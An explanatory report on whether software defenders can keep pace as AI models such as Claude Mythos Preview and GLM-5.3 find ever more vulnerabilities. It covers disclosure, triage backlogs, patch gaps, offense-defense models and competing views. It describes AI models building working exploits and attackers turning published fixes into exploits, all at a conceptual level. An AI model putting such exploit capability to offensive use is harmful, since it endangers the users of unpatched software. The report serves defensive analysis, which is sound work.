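# Whether defenders keep pace as each new AI model finds more software vulnerabilities

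## How software flaws are found, fixed and found again

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use to do something the software's owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking over a machine. Developers, outside researchers and criminals have hunted for such flaws for decades. They read code or use fuzzing, in which an automated tool feeds a program a very large number of generated inputs and checks for crashes. Since early 2026 they have also had AI models that can read a large body of code, guess where a flaw might be and test the guess by running the program.

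New AI models find flaws in software that people, fuzzers and earlier models had already searched. Someone then has to check each flaw, fix it and get the fix onto the machines that need it. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, write that AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. They cite a count of vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026 that passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. People disagree about whether defenders, who fix and update software, can keep pace, and part of the dispute is over what keeping pace would mean.

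### From discovery to installation

A flaw from the spring of 2026 in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library, went through all the usual steps. Makers of other programs and devices build wolfSSL into their products so that the products can communicate securely. Websites and devices prove their identity with certificates, which are digitally signed files, and wolfSSL omitted a necessary check when verifying them. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, found the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, the model also built an exploit, a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to cause harm. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

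In such a search, the model usually runs inside a harness, software that gives it tools, splits up the search and checks its findings. The search produces candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or hypothesis before triage. Triage means checking whether a reported flaw is real, how severe it is and whether it is already known. For Anthropic's scans of open-source software, outside security firms do most of this work. They reproduce the problem and reassess its severity, then they or Anthropic's staff look for an existing fix and write a report.

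Reviewers triage potential flaws more slowly than AI models find them. By 22 May, Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the potential flaws it found in open-source software as high or critical in severity, and reviewers had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 to be real, about nine in ten, but only 1,094 to deserve the high or critical rating, so the model had overrated nearly a third of the real flaws. More than two thirds of the 6,202 were still waiting for review. A backlog had also formed with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. While Anthropic researchers validated and filed one Firefox flaw it had found, it produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, then encouraged them to send everything in bulk without validating each item.

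Once a finding passes triage, the finder reports it privately to the software's maintainers and publishes it only after a fix or a deadline. This practice is called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic describes the industry convention as publishing 90 days after discovery or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update. Anthropic's own policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, covers open-source software, and closed-source software that the company is authorised to search. A flaw is called a zero-day until a fix exists, usually because the maintainers do not know about it.

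Only the maintainers can put a fix into the official version. In the wolfSSL case, they also reserved a number for the flaw, CVE-2026-5194, in the CVE catalogue, the public list of disclosed vulnerabilities. MITRE's entry, *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), gives 30 March 2026 as the reservation date and 9 April as the publication date. According to the security vendor Penligent, the maintainers merged the fix into their public code on 6 April. They released the fixed version, 5.9.1, on 8 April. In the release notes, reproduced on an Openwall mailing list (2026), they thank Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic for reporting the flaw.

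Nine days from reserving the number to releasing the fix is quick, although wolfSSL may have received the private report before 30 March. Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

For two of the nine days, anyone could read the fix, but users had no release to install. The time between a fix becoming visible and users running the fixed version is called the patch gap. It is risky because a change in the code points to the flaw it repairs. For wolfSSL, the gap stayed open after 8 April because the library is built into routers, industrial controllers and other equipment. Each manufacturer has to build version 5.9.1 into new firmware, which the device's owner then has to install. BeyondMachines' *wolfSSL Patches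 Critical Certificate Forgery Vulnerability Affecting Billions of Devices* warns that older or unsupported devices may never get the fix. The flaw on such a device is an n-day, meaning that it is publicly known or already fixed but still present because nobody has updated the machine.

A company that searches its own code can skip some of these steps, because the finder and the fixer work for the same employer. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, used a model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the tool's first three weeks. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The figures are only loosely comparable, because the larger one is not limited to severe flaws and many of the 530 reports were still recent. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the fact that open-source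 fixes usually depend on volunteers who work through coordinated disclosure.

### Two classes of flaw

A vulnerability class is a group of flaws with the same kind of cause. The best-known class is memory errors. For example, a program might reserve space for a 100-character message but never check the length of what arrives. A 150-character message would then overwrite whatever the program stored next to that space. Often the program just crashes, but an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully may be able to take control of it. wolfSSL 5.9.1 also fixed an error of this kind, a heap buffer overflow, which overwrites data in the part of memory that a program requests while it runs.

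A missing permission check is a different kind of flaw. Suppose patients log in to a clinic's website to read their test results. The site checks that a visitor has logged in but not that the results belong to that visitor, so any patient can read any other patient's results. The program runs as written, without crashing or damaging memory, but the code leaves out a rule that the clinic took for granted.

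A fuzzer that looks for crashes can detect many memory errors without any knowledge of what the program is for. It can't detect the flaw in the clinic's website, because the program does something its owner didn't intend without crashing. Finding that kind of flaw requires working out the intended rule from the code, the documentation or common sense, and a model that can read has an advantage over a fuzzer at this. The wolfSSL certificate flaw is more like the clinic's flaw than the overflow, since the library accepted something that it should have refused. Its CVE entry classifies it as CWE-295, improper certificate validation.

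### What "finding it again" can mean

When people say that a new model has found the same old flaws again, they may be describing any of three events.

The model may have found a new flaw of a familiar class, such as another buffer overflow in a program where developers have already fixed fifty. The earlier fixes did not fail, but the way the programmers work keeps producing overflows, and fixing them one at a time will not prevent new ones. The defence is to prevent the whole class of flaw, for instance by writing new code in a language that rules out most memory errors, or by sending every request for a patient's record through one piece of code that always checks permission.

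The model may instead have found a variant, a flaw closely related to one already fixed, either elsewhere in the code or left open by an incomplete fix. For example, wolfSSL version 5.9.1 contained a repair for another certificate flaw, CVE-2026-5501. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-K8YY7WWS · wolfSSL* records that Mythos Preview found the repair incomplete, and that the security firm Calif confirmed the finding and rated it high in severity. Users who had promptly installed 5.9.1 were still exposed. To prevent variants, whoever writes the fix has to identify the underlying mistake, test the repair against more than the one reported input and search the rest of the code for the same mistake.

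The remaining event is finding a known flaw on a machine that nobody has updated with the fix. Better code and better fixes don't protect that machine. Its owner needs an update that arrives and installs without trouble, or a replacement if the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates. If neither is possible, BeyondMachines recommends isolating the device from the internet and monitoring it.

### The models, February to November 2026

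Who can use a model matters as much as what it can do. Developers of the strongest closed models have turned to staged access, which means giving a cyber-capable model first to vetted defenders and only later, or with safeguards, to others. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so its developer cannot take it back or restrict its users after release. The models that matter most for the question of keeping pace are these:

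- February 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, was the predecessor against which *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the next model.
- April 2026: Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, was the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. Anthropic released it only to selected defenders, through a programme named Project Glasswing.
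- June 2026: GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also Z.ai), cost about half as much to run as leading closed models, as reported in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).
- August 2026: GLM-5.3, also from Zhipu, found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects in the company's own tests, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).
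- 5 November 2026: GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents as a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes, went first to selected security customers.
- 9 November 2026: Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers to vetted organisations, scored 89.6% on a test called CVE Rediscovery, against 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Several of these models are versions of one another or of more widely released models. Anthropic began the practice in June with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 is the public version, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that it hands certain cyber requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are related in the same way, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). GPT-6 Cyber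 is a variant of GPT-6 Astra, a general model from September, and OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026).

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to post-training, the further training that a developer applies to a finished base model, and says that cyber ability grew faster than the company expected. For that reason, Zhipu withheld the weights when it announced the model on 14 August, then released them on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier.

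Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' point that another closed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, soon matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Release dates are a rough guide to when a model begins to add to defenders' work. For example, wolfSSL reserved its CVE number on 30 March, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

### Three tests of keeping pace

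Defenders could be said to keep pace if the backlog of known unfixed flaws shrinks, if fixes reach users before exploits do, or if the next model finds less than the last. These are separate tests, and a defender can pass one and fail another. The backlog follows a simple identity:

next backlog = backlog + confirmed findings − fixes

In a hypothetical example, a router maker and a browser team each have 100 known unfixed flaws. Two models search their code, one after the other.

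| Team and model | Backlog | Confirmed findings | Fixes | Next backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router maker, first model | 100 | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Router maker, second model | 70 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Browser team, first model | 100 | 60 | 20 | 140 |
| Browser team, second model | 140 | 45 | 20 | 165 |

The router maker's backlog falls from 100 to 60, so it passes the backlog test. It fails the test of the next model, which found 60 flaws where the earlier one had found 40. Suppose owners take 30 days to install new firmware and attackers need 5 days to turn a visible fix into an exploit. Customers are then exposed for 25 days after each fix. The table doesn't show this exposure, because a flaw leaves the backlog once the maker fixes it, even if owners haven't installed the fix.

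The browser team is in the opposite position. The second model finds 45 flaws, fewer than the first model's 60, and the browser updates itself within 2 days, before attackers can derive an exploit from the fix. But the team repairs only 20 flaws in each period, and its backlog grows to 165. Fast updates don't protect users from these unrepaired flaws, and an attacker who independently finds one can exploit it before the team fixes it.

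A flaw with an incomplete fix is counted twice, once when it is first found and again when a model finds a variant that the fix missed. If 10 of the router maker's first 70 fixes were incomplete and the second model found a variant of each flaw, those variants would account for 10 of its 60 findings. The final backlog would have been 50 if those 10 fixes had been complete.

Real counts are harder to fit into the identity. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 patches, which leaves 4,458 without a known patch. Some of those may already be fixed, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without a public advisory and Anthropic then has to look for the repair itself. Others may not be flaws, since by May the company had sent out 1,129 reports without vetting them, at the maintainers' request. But the figure also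 omits every candidate that still awaits triage, so a shortage of reviewers can make a backlog look smaller than it is by holding down the number of confirmed findings.

A later model may find fewer flaws in a program than an earlier one because its operators put less effort into the search, or more because developers have added new code since the earlier search. A fall in findings suggests that the program's flaws are running out only if the code and the search effort have stayed roughly the same.

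## Four views on whether defenders can keep pace

Few people in this dispute deny that AI models find real flaws, or that many of those flaws go unrepaired for a long time. The dispute is about what follows. Mozilla and Anthropic expect defenders to win in the end, because a program contains a finite number of flaws. A second group thinks the shortage of people to repair software will decide the outcome. A third thinks developers should prevent whole classes of flaws instead of repairing them one at a time. A fourth thinks the alarm is out of proportion, because attackers use very few of the flaws that anyone finds. Several people hold parts of more than one view.

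### Flaws are finite

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the most confident case for defenders. It came out with Firefox 150, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* attributes the Mozilla piece's central claim to Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer.

On this view, attackers have had the upper hand because a browser has so many places where a flaw could sit that its developers could never check them all thoroughly, while an attacker needed only one. Since browser makers didn't expect to eliminate exploits, they tried to make each one so expensive that only attackers with almost unlimited budgets could afford it, and even they would hesitate to use it up. Firefox, for instance, runs each website in its own sandbox, a process with restricted powers, so attackers try to combine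 a flaw in the code that displays pages with another that lets them escape the sandbox.

Fuzzers helped, but they reach some parts of a program much better than others. Elite researchers read the source code and reasoned about it to find flaws that fuzzers missed, but this work is slow and few people can do it. In Mozilla's account, the gap between what machines and people could find favoured attackers, because an attacker can spend months of an expert's time hunting for a single flaw, while no defender can do that for every part of a browser. A model that reads code as well as an expert makes it practical to search the whole browser this way. Mozilla had found no category of flaw, however complex, that people can find and Mythos Preview can't.

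Mozilla had also seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it doubts that later models will uncover kinds of flaw that people can't understand. Engineers build Firefox in modules so that people can reason about whether each part is correct, which limits how complicated its flaws can be. A footnote adds that if AI writes more of the code and people can no longer follow it, the complexity of flaws could grow at least as fast as the ability to find them.

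Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) make a similar forecast in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, comparing language models to fuzzers. When developers first used fuzzers on a large scale, people worried that the tools would help attackers find flaws faster. The tools did help attackers, but fuzzing is now a routine part of defence. The Anthropic researchers expect language models to follow the same path, because defenders will direct their resources more efficiently and fix flaws before new code ships. Murphy and Stone (2025) describe one such fix in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. Google used AI to find a flaw in the database engine SQLite that human reviewers had missed, and the flaw was fixed before the code was released.

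Carlini and colleagues write that attackers could gain in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly, and that the transition may be "tumultuous" in any case. Anthropic sells the models that it expects to help defenders, so it has a commercial stake in the forecast.

Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the nonprofit behind the certificate service Let's Encrypt, gives a more divided forecast in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026). He reasons that a program has a certain number of vulnerabilities and that each repair reduces that number by one, though a repair can also introduce a new flaw and nobody could tell if the count had reached zero. Still, he guesses that projects with the means and motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. He expects cheap searches with language models to help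 poorer defenders catch up with richer ones, as Firefox is doing with Google's better-funded Chrome. But he thinks projects that can't or won't search their code this way will be extremely vulnerable. Some lack money or developers' time, some can't update their users' software quickly, and some have maintainers who oppose using language models at all.

The case for defenders thus has four premises: defenders can find nearly every flaw that an attacker could, they usually find it first, they fix what they find, and new code does not add flaws faster than they remove old ones. Mozilla is unusually well placed on all four, with a paid security team, a long history of testing and a browser that updates itself.

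### When more searching helps attackers first

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents a model in which early gains for attackers and later gains for defenders have the same cause. In its first example, a country builds a wall along its border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful. In software, the places to cover are the undiscovered flaws.

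Suppose a program has N flaws, and an attacker and a defender both search it. A is the attacker's effort and D the defender's, in units chosen so that one unit yields one expected discovery. The attacker acquires a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has not found. The expected number of zero-days is:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The left-hand factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the fraction is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If both sides put in the same effort x, up to N, the product is x(N − x)/N, which rises until each side has found half the flaws and then falls. The table applies the formula to a program with 100 flaws and one with 10,000.

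| Effort of each side | Attacker's zero-days, 100 flaws | Attacker's zero-days, 10,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 10 |
| 50 | 25 | about 50 |
| 90 | 9 | about 89 |
| 100 | 0 | 99 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender both search a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so nearly all the flaws the attacker finds are unknown to the defender. When both search a lot, the defender has found most of the flaws that exist. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

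The two columns also show the importance of an older argument over whether flaws are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each repair noticeably reduces what an attacker could find, but if they are dense, a team can repair 50 flaws and an attacker will find 50 others. As Garfinkel and Dafoe recount, Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaw as a defender, so defensive searching barely reduces the number of flaws available to the attacker. A RAND study of how often separate parties find the same flaw supported this, though not conclusively. In the 2019 model, Rescorla's conclusion holds at low levels of effort, when a team can find only 50 of 10,000 flaws, but not at high levels, when it can find 9,000.

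Cheap AI search increases the effort of both attackers and defenders, which moves every program down the table. A browser that people have searched for decades may already be past its halfway point, while a neglected program with many more flaws has not yet reached its own. The same new model could then make the browser's users safer and the other program's users less safe, which is close to what Aas predicts.

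Nobody can directly observe N, the number of vulnerabilities in a program. Alex Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, writes in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that the value of N is one of the hardest questions a security engineer has to answer. He notes that a team can count the flaws it knows about and estimate the rest from how long past flaws went undiscovered. But a new search technique can suddenly make such estimates useless, and he remembers this happening with an earlier generation of fuzzers.

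Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. In their appendix, they relax these assumptions and find that the basic pattern still holds with diminishing returns and related discoveries.

Defenders benefit when both sides tend to find the same flaws. In the extreme case, both sides run the same model with the same effort and find the same flaws, so the attacker gets no zero-days, however much effort each side puts in. There are signs of such overlap. Valsorda, an engineer who works on the security of the Go programming language, writes that many flaws are now "shallow" to language models. A maintainer can ban someone who sends careless reports and wait for another person's model to report the same flaw properly. However, when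 two searches find the same flaws, it may be because few are left, or only because both models are good at finding the same easy ones.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's long-run conclusion depends on the least realistic assumption, that no new flaws arrive. Defence wins decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems and find them faster than new ones arrive. In the model, a flaw is also harmless once the defender knows about it, as if repairing it and installing the fix took no time.

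### Repair is the scarce resource

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, study the work that the model leaves out. Bugonomics is their name for the economics of producing, proving, prioritising and fixing flaws. They divide the cost of a search campaign into five parts:

total cost = generating candidates + validating them + establishing impact + preparing repairs + reviewing and shipping repairs

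Language models have made it much easier to identify possible vulnerabilities. They can also write test cases and draft patches, but someone responsible for the software still has to understand a change before releasing it.

In a hypothetical campaign, a model produces 100 candidate vulnerabilities at $50 each. An expert who costs $150 an hour spends an hour checking each one. Twenty turn out to be real, and each needs ten hours of repair, review and release work. The model costs $5,000 and labor costs $45,000, for a total of $2,500 per fix. If the model becomes ten times cheaper, the cost per fix falls by only 9%, to $2,275. If the campaign instead keeps spending $5,000 on the model and gets 1,000 candidates of the same quality, the labor rises from 300 hours to 3,000.

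Pesoli and colleagues make a similar estimate for 112 reports that Anthropic sent to Mozilla after a search with Claude Opus 4.6. They assume that each report took between half an hour and two hours to check, at $100 to $250 an hour, or $5,600 to $56,000 in total. They assume that using the model cost $5,000 to $20,000. These figures are illustrative because neither company has published the real costs. According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 reports described real bugs, but somebody had to work out which ones mattered for security. Mozilla classed 22 of them as vulnerabilities.

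In open-source projects, volunteers do much of this work. To handle a plausible report, a maintainer may have to trace through unfamiliar code, find out whether an attacker could control the input, check which versions have the flaw, test the side effects of a patch and coordinate a release. Many maintainers have only nights and weekends for this, while a company can budget for the hours. Pesoli and colleagues think complaints about low-quality AI reports are justified, but they see a larger problem in companies depending on open-source software without paying their share of its upkeep. They want those companies to pay for finding and validating a vulnerability and drafting a patch before contacting a maintainer. They would measure success by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time.

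Murphy and Stone place the shortage later in the process, among the organisations that have to install fixes. They call many of these organisations "trailing-edge", meaning that they rely on old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. A theory of what happens when both sides invest more is irrelevant to such companies, because they may not invest at all. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, if the defender makes no effort, the attacker can use every flaw it finds.

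Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, had a security department but still failed to install a patch everywhere it was needed. In March 2017, the developers of a web component that Equifax used announced a critical vulnerability in it. The government alerted Equifax, whose staff patched within days but missed one old application because the process relied on employees knowing what software ran where. Attackers got in two months later and took records on about 148 million Americans. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of the company's systems.

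Murphy and Stone think that most trailing-edge companies have escaped attacks because capable attackers were few and each attack took skilled labour. Neglecting security was therefore often a reasonable gamble. AI makes that gamble worse because it lets more people attack more targets and turn published fixes into exploits sooner. A company that starts to invest only after an attack may need years to replace its old systems, and may have to compete with other victims for the same specialists.

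They did not think writing fixes was the bottleneck. Their evidence was that software makers had fixed 96.9% of the flaws reported by Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, within the team's deadline, including extensions. That record dates from before 2026, when maintainers began to receive thousands of AI findings, and it is weak evidence of how volunteers cope with such numbers.

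Neither paper rules out that the optimists are right about the long run. Murphy and Stone expect defenders to benefit as AI checks more code before release, keeps better inventories and spots intruders on company networks. But most of the code in use was written before any of that was possible. Murphy and Stone's pessimism, like that of Pesoli and colleagues about maintainers, depends only on discovery and attack speeding up more than checking, repair and installation.

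### Whole classes have to go

Defenders could keep pace more easily if one repair could remove thousands of flaws. Gaynor once helped a team with an old program of a few hundred thousand lines in which two classes of flaw made up more than 90% of the vulnerabilities. One was SQL injection, which affected every database query in the program. The program built each query by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor had typed, so the visitor's text could become part of the instruction to the database.

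The team wrote a single function that keeps the instruction separate from the visitor's text. It then moved every query to that function, often by automatic search and replace, rather than reviewing the queries one at a time. An automatic check then rejected any new code that accessed the database another way. The job took a week or two and fixed thousands of vulnerabilities, and the check kept them from coming back. Memory-safe languages such as Rust apply the same idea to memory errors.

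Gaynor argues that vulnerability research should teach a project which mistakes its tools and building blocks allow, and that a team wastes most of this information if it only repairs each flaw. He thinks even a team overwhelmed by reports should make large technical changes, accepting somewhat slower repair of individual flaws and dividing the larger change into steps that are each useful alone. Otherwise, he expects the team to stay overwhelmed. He concedes that some flaws have no such general remedy, but he counts six of the top ten causes of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, including the top three, as ones developers can address systematically.

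ISRG supports the move to Rust, and Aas gives two further reasons for it. He thinks that language models work better in languages with stricter rules, and that they make it easier to move old C and C++ code into such languages, especially when a project has thorough tests. He also knows of a few projects in which models find few vulnerabilities, which he credits to the projects' choice of technology, their testing and verification, and the limits they set on what the software does.

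Firefox offers a small example of prevention. Pesoli and colleagues report that its engineers, reading logs of the AI searches, saw the model repeatedly try the same kind of escape. Each attempt failed because of an earlier change to the browser's design, whose value would not show up in a count of flaws found.

The obstacle is the amount of work needed to rewrite old code. Mozilla helped create Rust and adopted it early, yet it says that it can't stop everything else to rewrite decades of C++, and that Rust prevents only certain classes of vulnerability, though very common ones. An easier migration would need AI systems that are good at restructuring old code, but in 2025 Murphy and Stone reported that they struggled considerably more with this than with writing new code.

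Some classes of flaw are also harder to fix with a general remedy. Pesoli and colleagues point out that missing permission checks, like the one in the clinic's website, often share no code pattern that a tool could look for. Gaynor's programme therefore depends on how many of the dangerous flaws share a preventable cause, and on whether teams can remove that cause while reports keep arriving.

### The alarm is overstated

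Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, questions how often unfixed flaws are a serious danger. All the arguments so far assume that they are. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation* (2026), an Open Source Security podcast interview, he says published CVEs rose by about 45% in the first half of 2026, while known exploited vulnerabilities rose by only 5 to 10%. VulnCheck's catalogue of flaws with public evidence of exploitation covers less than 2% of all CVEs.

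Garrity attributes this to the limited number of attackers, who know which products they want to break into and return to them repeatedly. Thousands of the year's new CVEs concern add-ons for the website software WordPress, which a company can avoid. On this view, defenders should find out which products attackers target, patch those fast and put extra protection in front of them. VulnCheck's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) advises defenders to prepare for more reports but keep prioritizing flaws that attackers exploit or probably will. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that, according to VulnCheck, attackers have exploited 1.3% of flaws found with AI, about the same share as for all vulnerabilities.

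There are economic reasons to expect this. Pesoli and colleagues observe that attackers choose the cheapest reliable route, and a stolen password or a deceived employee often costs less than a new exploit. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* suggests that fear of retaliation may hold some attackers back more than lack of ability does. Finding vulnerabilities more cheaply would not change much for either kind of attacker.

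The sceptics also doubt that Mythos Preview changed as much as Anthropic implied. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, security specialist Davi Ottenheimer complains that the seven pages on cyber capabilities in Anthropic's 244-page document about the model contain no baseline for comparison and no mention of fuzzers. Without a baseline, a reader can't tell how much the model adds to existing tools. Niels Provos, a former head of security at Stripe, showed that finding zero-days doesn't take a frontier model, according to Resilient Cyber's *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days*. He thinks this changes far less than the headlines suggest, since companies were already overwhelmed by vulnerabilities.

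Much of this argument rests on a test by the security company Aisle, which reproduced some of Anthropic's published discoveries with smaller and cheaper models. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that Aisle gave the models detailed help, such as which part of the code to examine and what kind of flaw to look for. This is an important limit because recognising a flaw in a page of code is much easier than finding it in a whole operating system. Epoch AI also separates finding a flaw from building an exploit for it, and judges that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits.

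Even if cheaper models are as good as the sceptics say, attackers can use them too. The sceptics' claim is therefore reassuring only when combined with Garrity's point that attackers have had plenty of flaws to choose from for years and have used few of them.

The security writer Bruce Schneier agrees with the criticism of Anthropic but is still worried. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), he and David Lie objected that Anthropic had not said how often the model raised false alarms. The review figures that Anthropic published in May partly answered this. Schneier and Lie also worried about industrial controls, medical devices and regional banking software. Mythos probably knows such systems less well, and an attacker with the right expertise could make up the difference. In June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Schneier rejected the idea that Mythos finds flaws better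 than other models do, and found it odd that so few of its discoveries had patches. On his blog page *Entries Tagged "patching"*, he repeats that other models can match Anthropic's and adds that "the truth is scary".

In Garrity's own data, the median time before a flaw's first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. He suspects that attackers are moving faster, though better detection could also explain the drop. Public records also miss some attacks. Pesoli and colleagues caution that skilled attackers use their best exploits sparingly, against targets whose incidents seldom become public, so seeing few zero-days doesn't mean that they matter little.

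Garrity starts from nearly the same observation as Murphy and Stone, that there have always been more open flaws than attackers had the time or need to use. He therefore expects things to continue much as they have, while Murphy and Stone think AI is about to remove this limit on attacks.

### Schneier's five unknowns

Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, does not pick a winner. In this essay, which he posted on 7 April 2026, he sketches an optimistic future in which AI writes programs on demand and repairs them continuously, then numbers the things that could prevent it:

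1. How well AI finds flaws in closed-source software. Schneier expected that it would soon need only a copy of the shipped product. On the same day, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could already find and exploit flaws in such software.
2. How much better AI gets at writing secure code. Models learned from a great deal of insecure code, but the ability to find flaws also gives developers a way to train them to avoid flaws.
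3. How quickly AI can produce reliable updates, and how quickly customers install them. Schneier is less confident about patching than about finding, because a patch requires a wider understanding of the system and more testing.
4. How plentiful flaws are and how easy to find, whether AI can find the subtle ones, and how much attackers coordinate with one another.
5. Whether defenders can trust their own AI systems. An attacker might feed such a system misleading input or tamper with the channels through which defensive systems share information.

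Schneier thinks new software will favour the defender if these things go well. He is less sure about old software, especially in devices that nobody maintains or that can't be updated. If defenders can find flaws there but not repair them, he expects attackers to concentrate on those devices. Defenders would then have to rely on systems that detect and block attacks before they reach the vulnerable code.

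### Where the views part

Some of these disagreements are about values or distant forecasts, but most come down to questions that evidence can inform:

1. Does the supply of flaws run down? Mozilla's case requires that continued searching with better models eventually yields less, at least in well-kept programs. If flaws are dense, or if new code brings them in quickly, searching can go on for years without a visible end.
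2. Do fixes hold? Aas's count falls from X to X−1 only if a repair is complete and adds no new flaw. Incomplete repairs would strengthen Gaynor's case for removing causes.
3. Can developers remove whole classes at a bearable cost? Gaynor's database example took a week or two, whereas Mozilla considers a full rewrite of its C++ code out of reach.
4. How fast can people and models write, check and install fixes? Pesoli and colleagues expect delay in validation and review, and Murphy and Stone expect it at installation. If AI shortens both, most of the pessimists' argument goes away.
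5. How much time does staged access buy? Carlini and colleagues want defenders to secure the most important systems before similar models become widely available. If cheaper models already do much the same work, the head start is short.
6. What have attackers done with the new capability? Garrity's position depends on exploitation continuing to grow far more slowly than discovery. A sustained rise in attacks on slow-moving organisations would instead bear out Murphy and Stone.

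## What earlier waves of automated testing left behind

Carlini and colleagues predict, based on the history of fuzzers, that AI models will worry defenders at first and later help them. That history is long enough to check. Google has continuously fuzzed open-source software since 2016 and the Linux kernel since 2017, and researchers have tracked thousands of the resulting reports.

### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

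The first fuzzers sent programs random input. In the early 1990s, Miller and colleagues tried this on 88 programs and crashed more than 24% of them, as Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *Raise or Check?*, recount. But random input seldom gets far into a program that rejects malformed data at the start. Coverage-guided fuzzers, of which AFL is one of the best known, get further because they track which code each input reaches:

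1. Before testing, a tool inserts markers into the program that record each branch, meaning each path the program can take at a decision point.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection and changes it at random.
3. It runs the program on the changed input.
4. If the input reached a new branch, the fuzzer adds it to the collection and builds on it later.
5. If the program crashed, the fuzzer saves the input so that a developer can repeat the crash.

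The fuzzer then goes back to the second step, often more than a thousand times a second. Many memory errors don't crash a program by themselves, so developers add sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program when such an error occurs.

Suppose a program reads four capital letters, compares them one at a time with the word WAVE, and has a flaw in code that runs only if all four match. Random guessing would take 26⁴, or about 457,000, tries on average to reach the flaw. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new branch, such as the first one that starts with W. If it then changes one random letter at a time, each further correct letter takes about 4 × 26 = 104 tries, and the whole word takes about 400.

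### OSS-Fuzz

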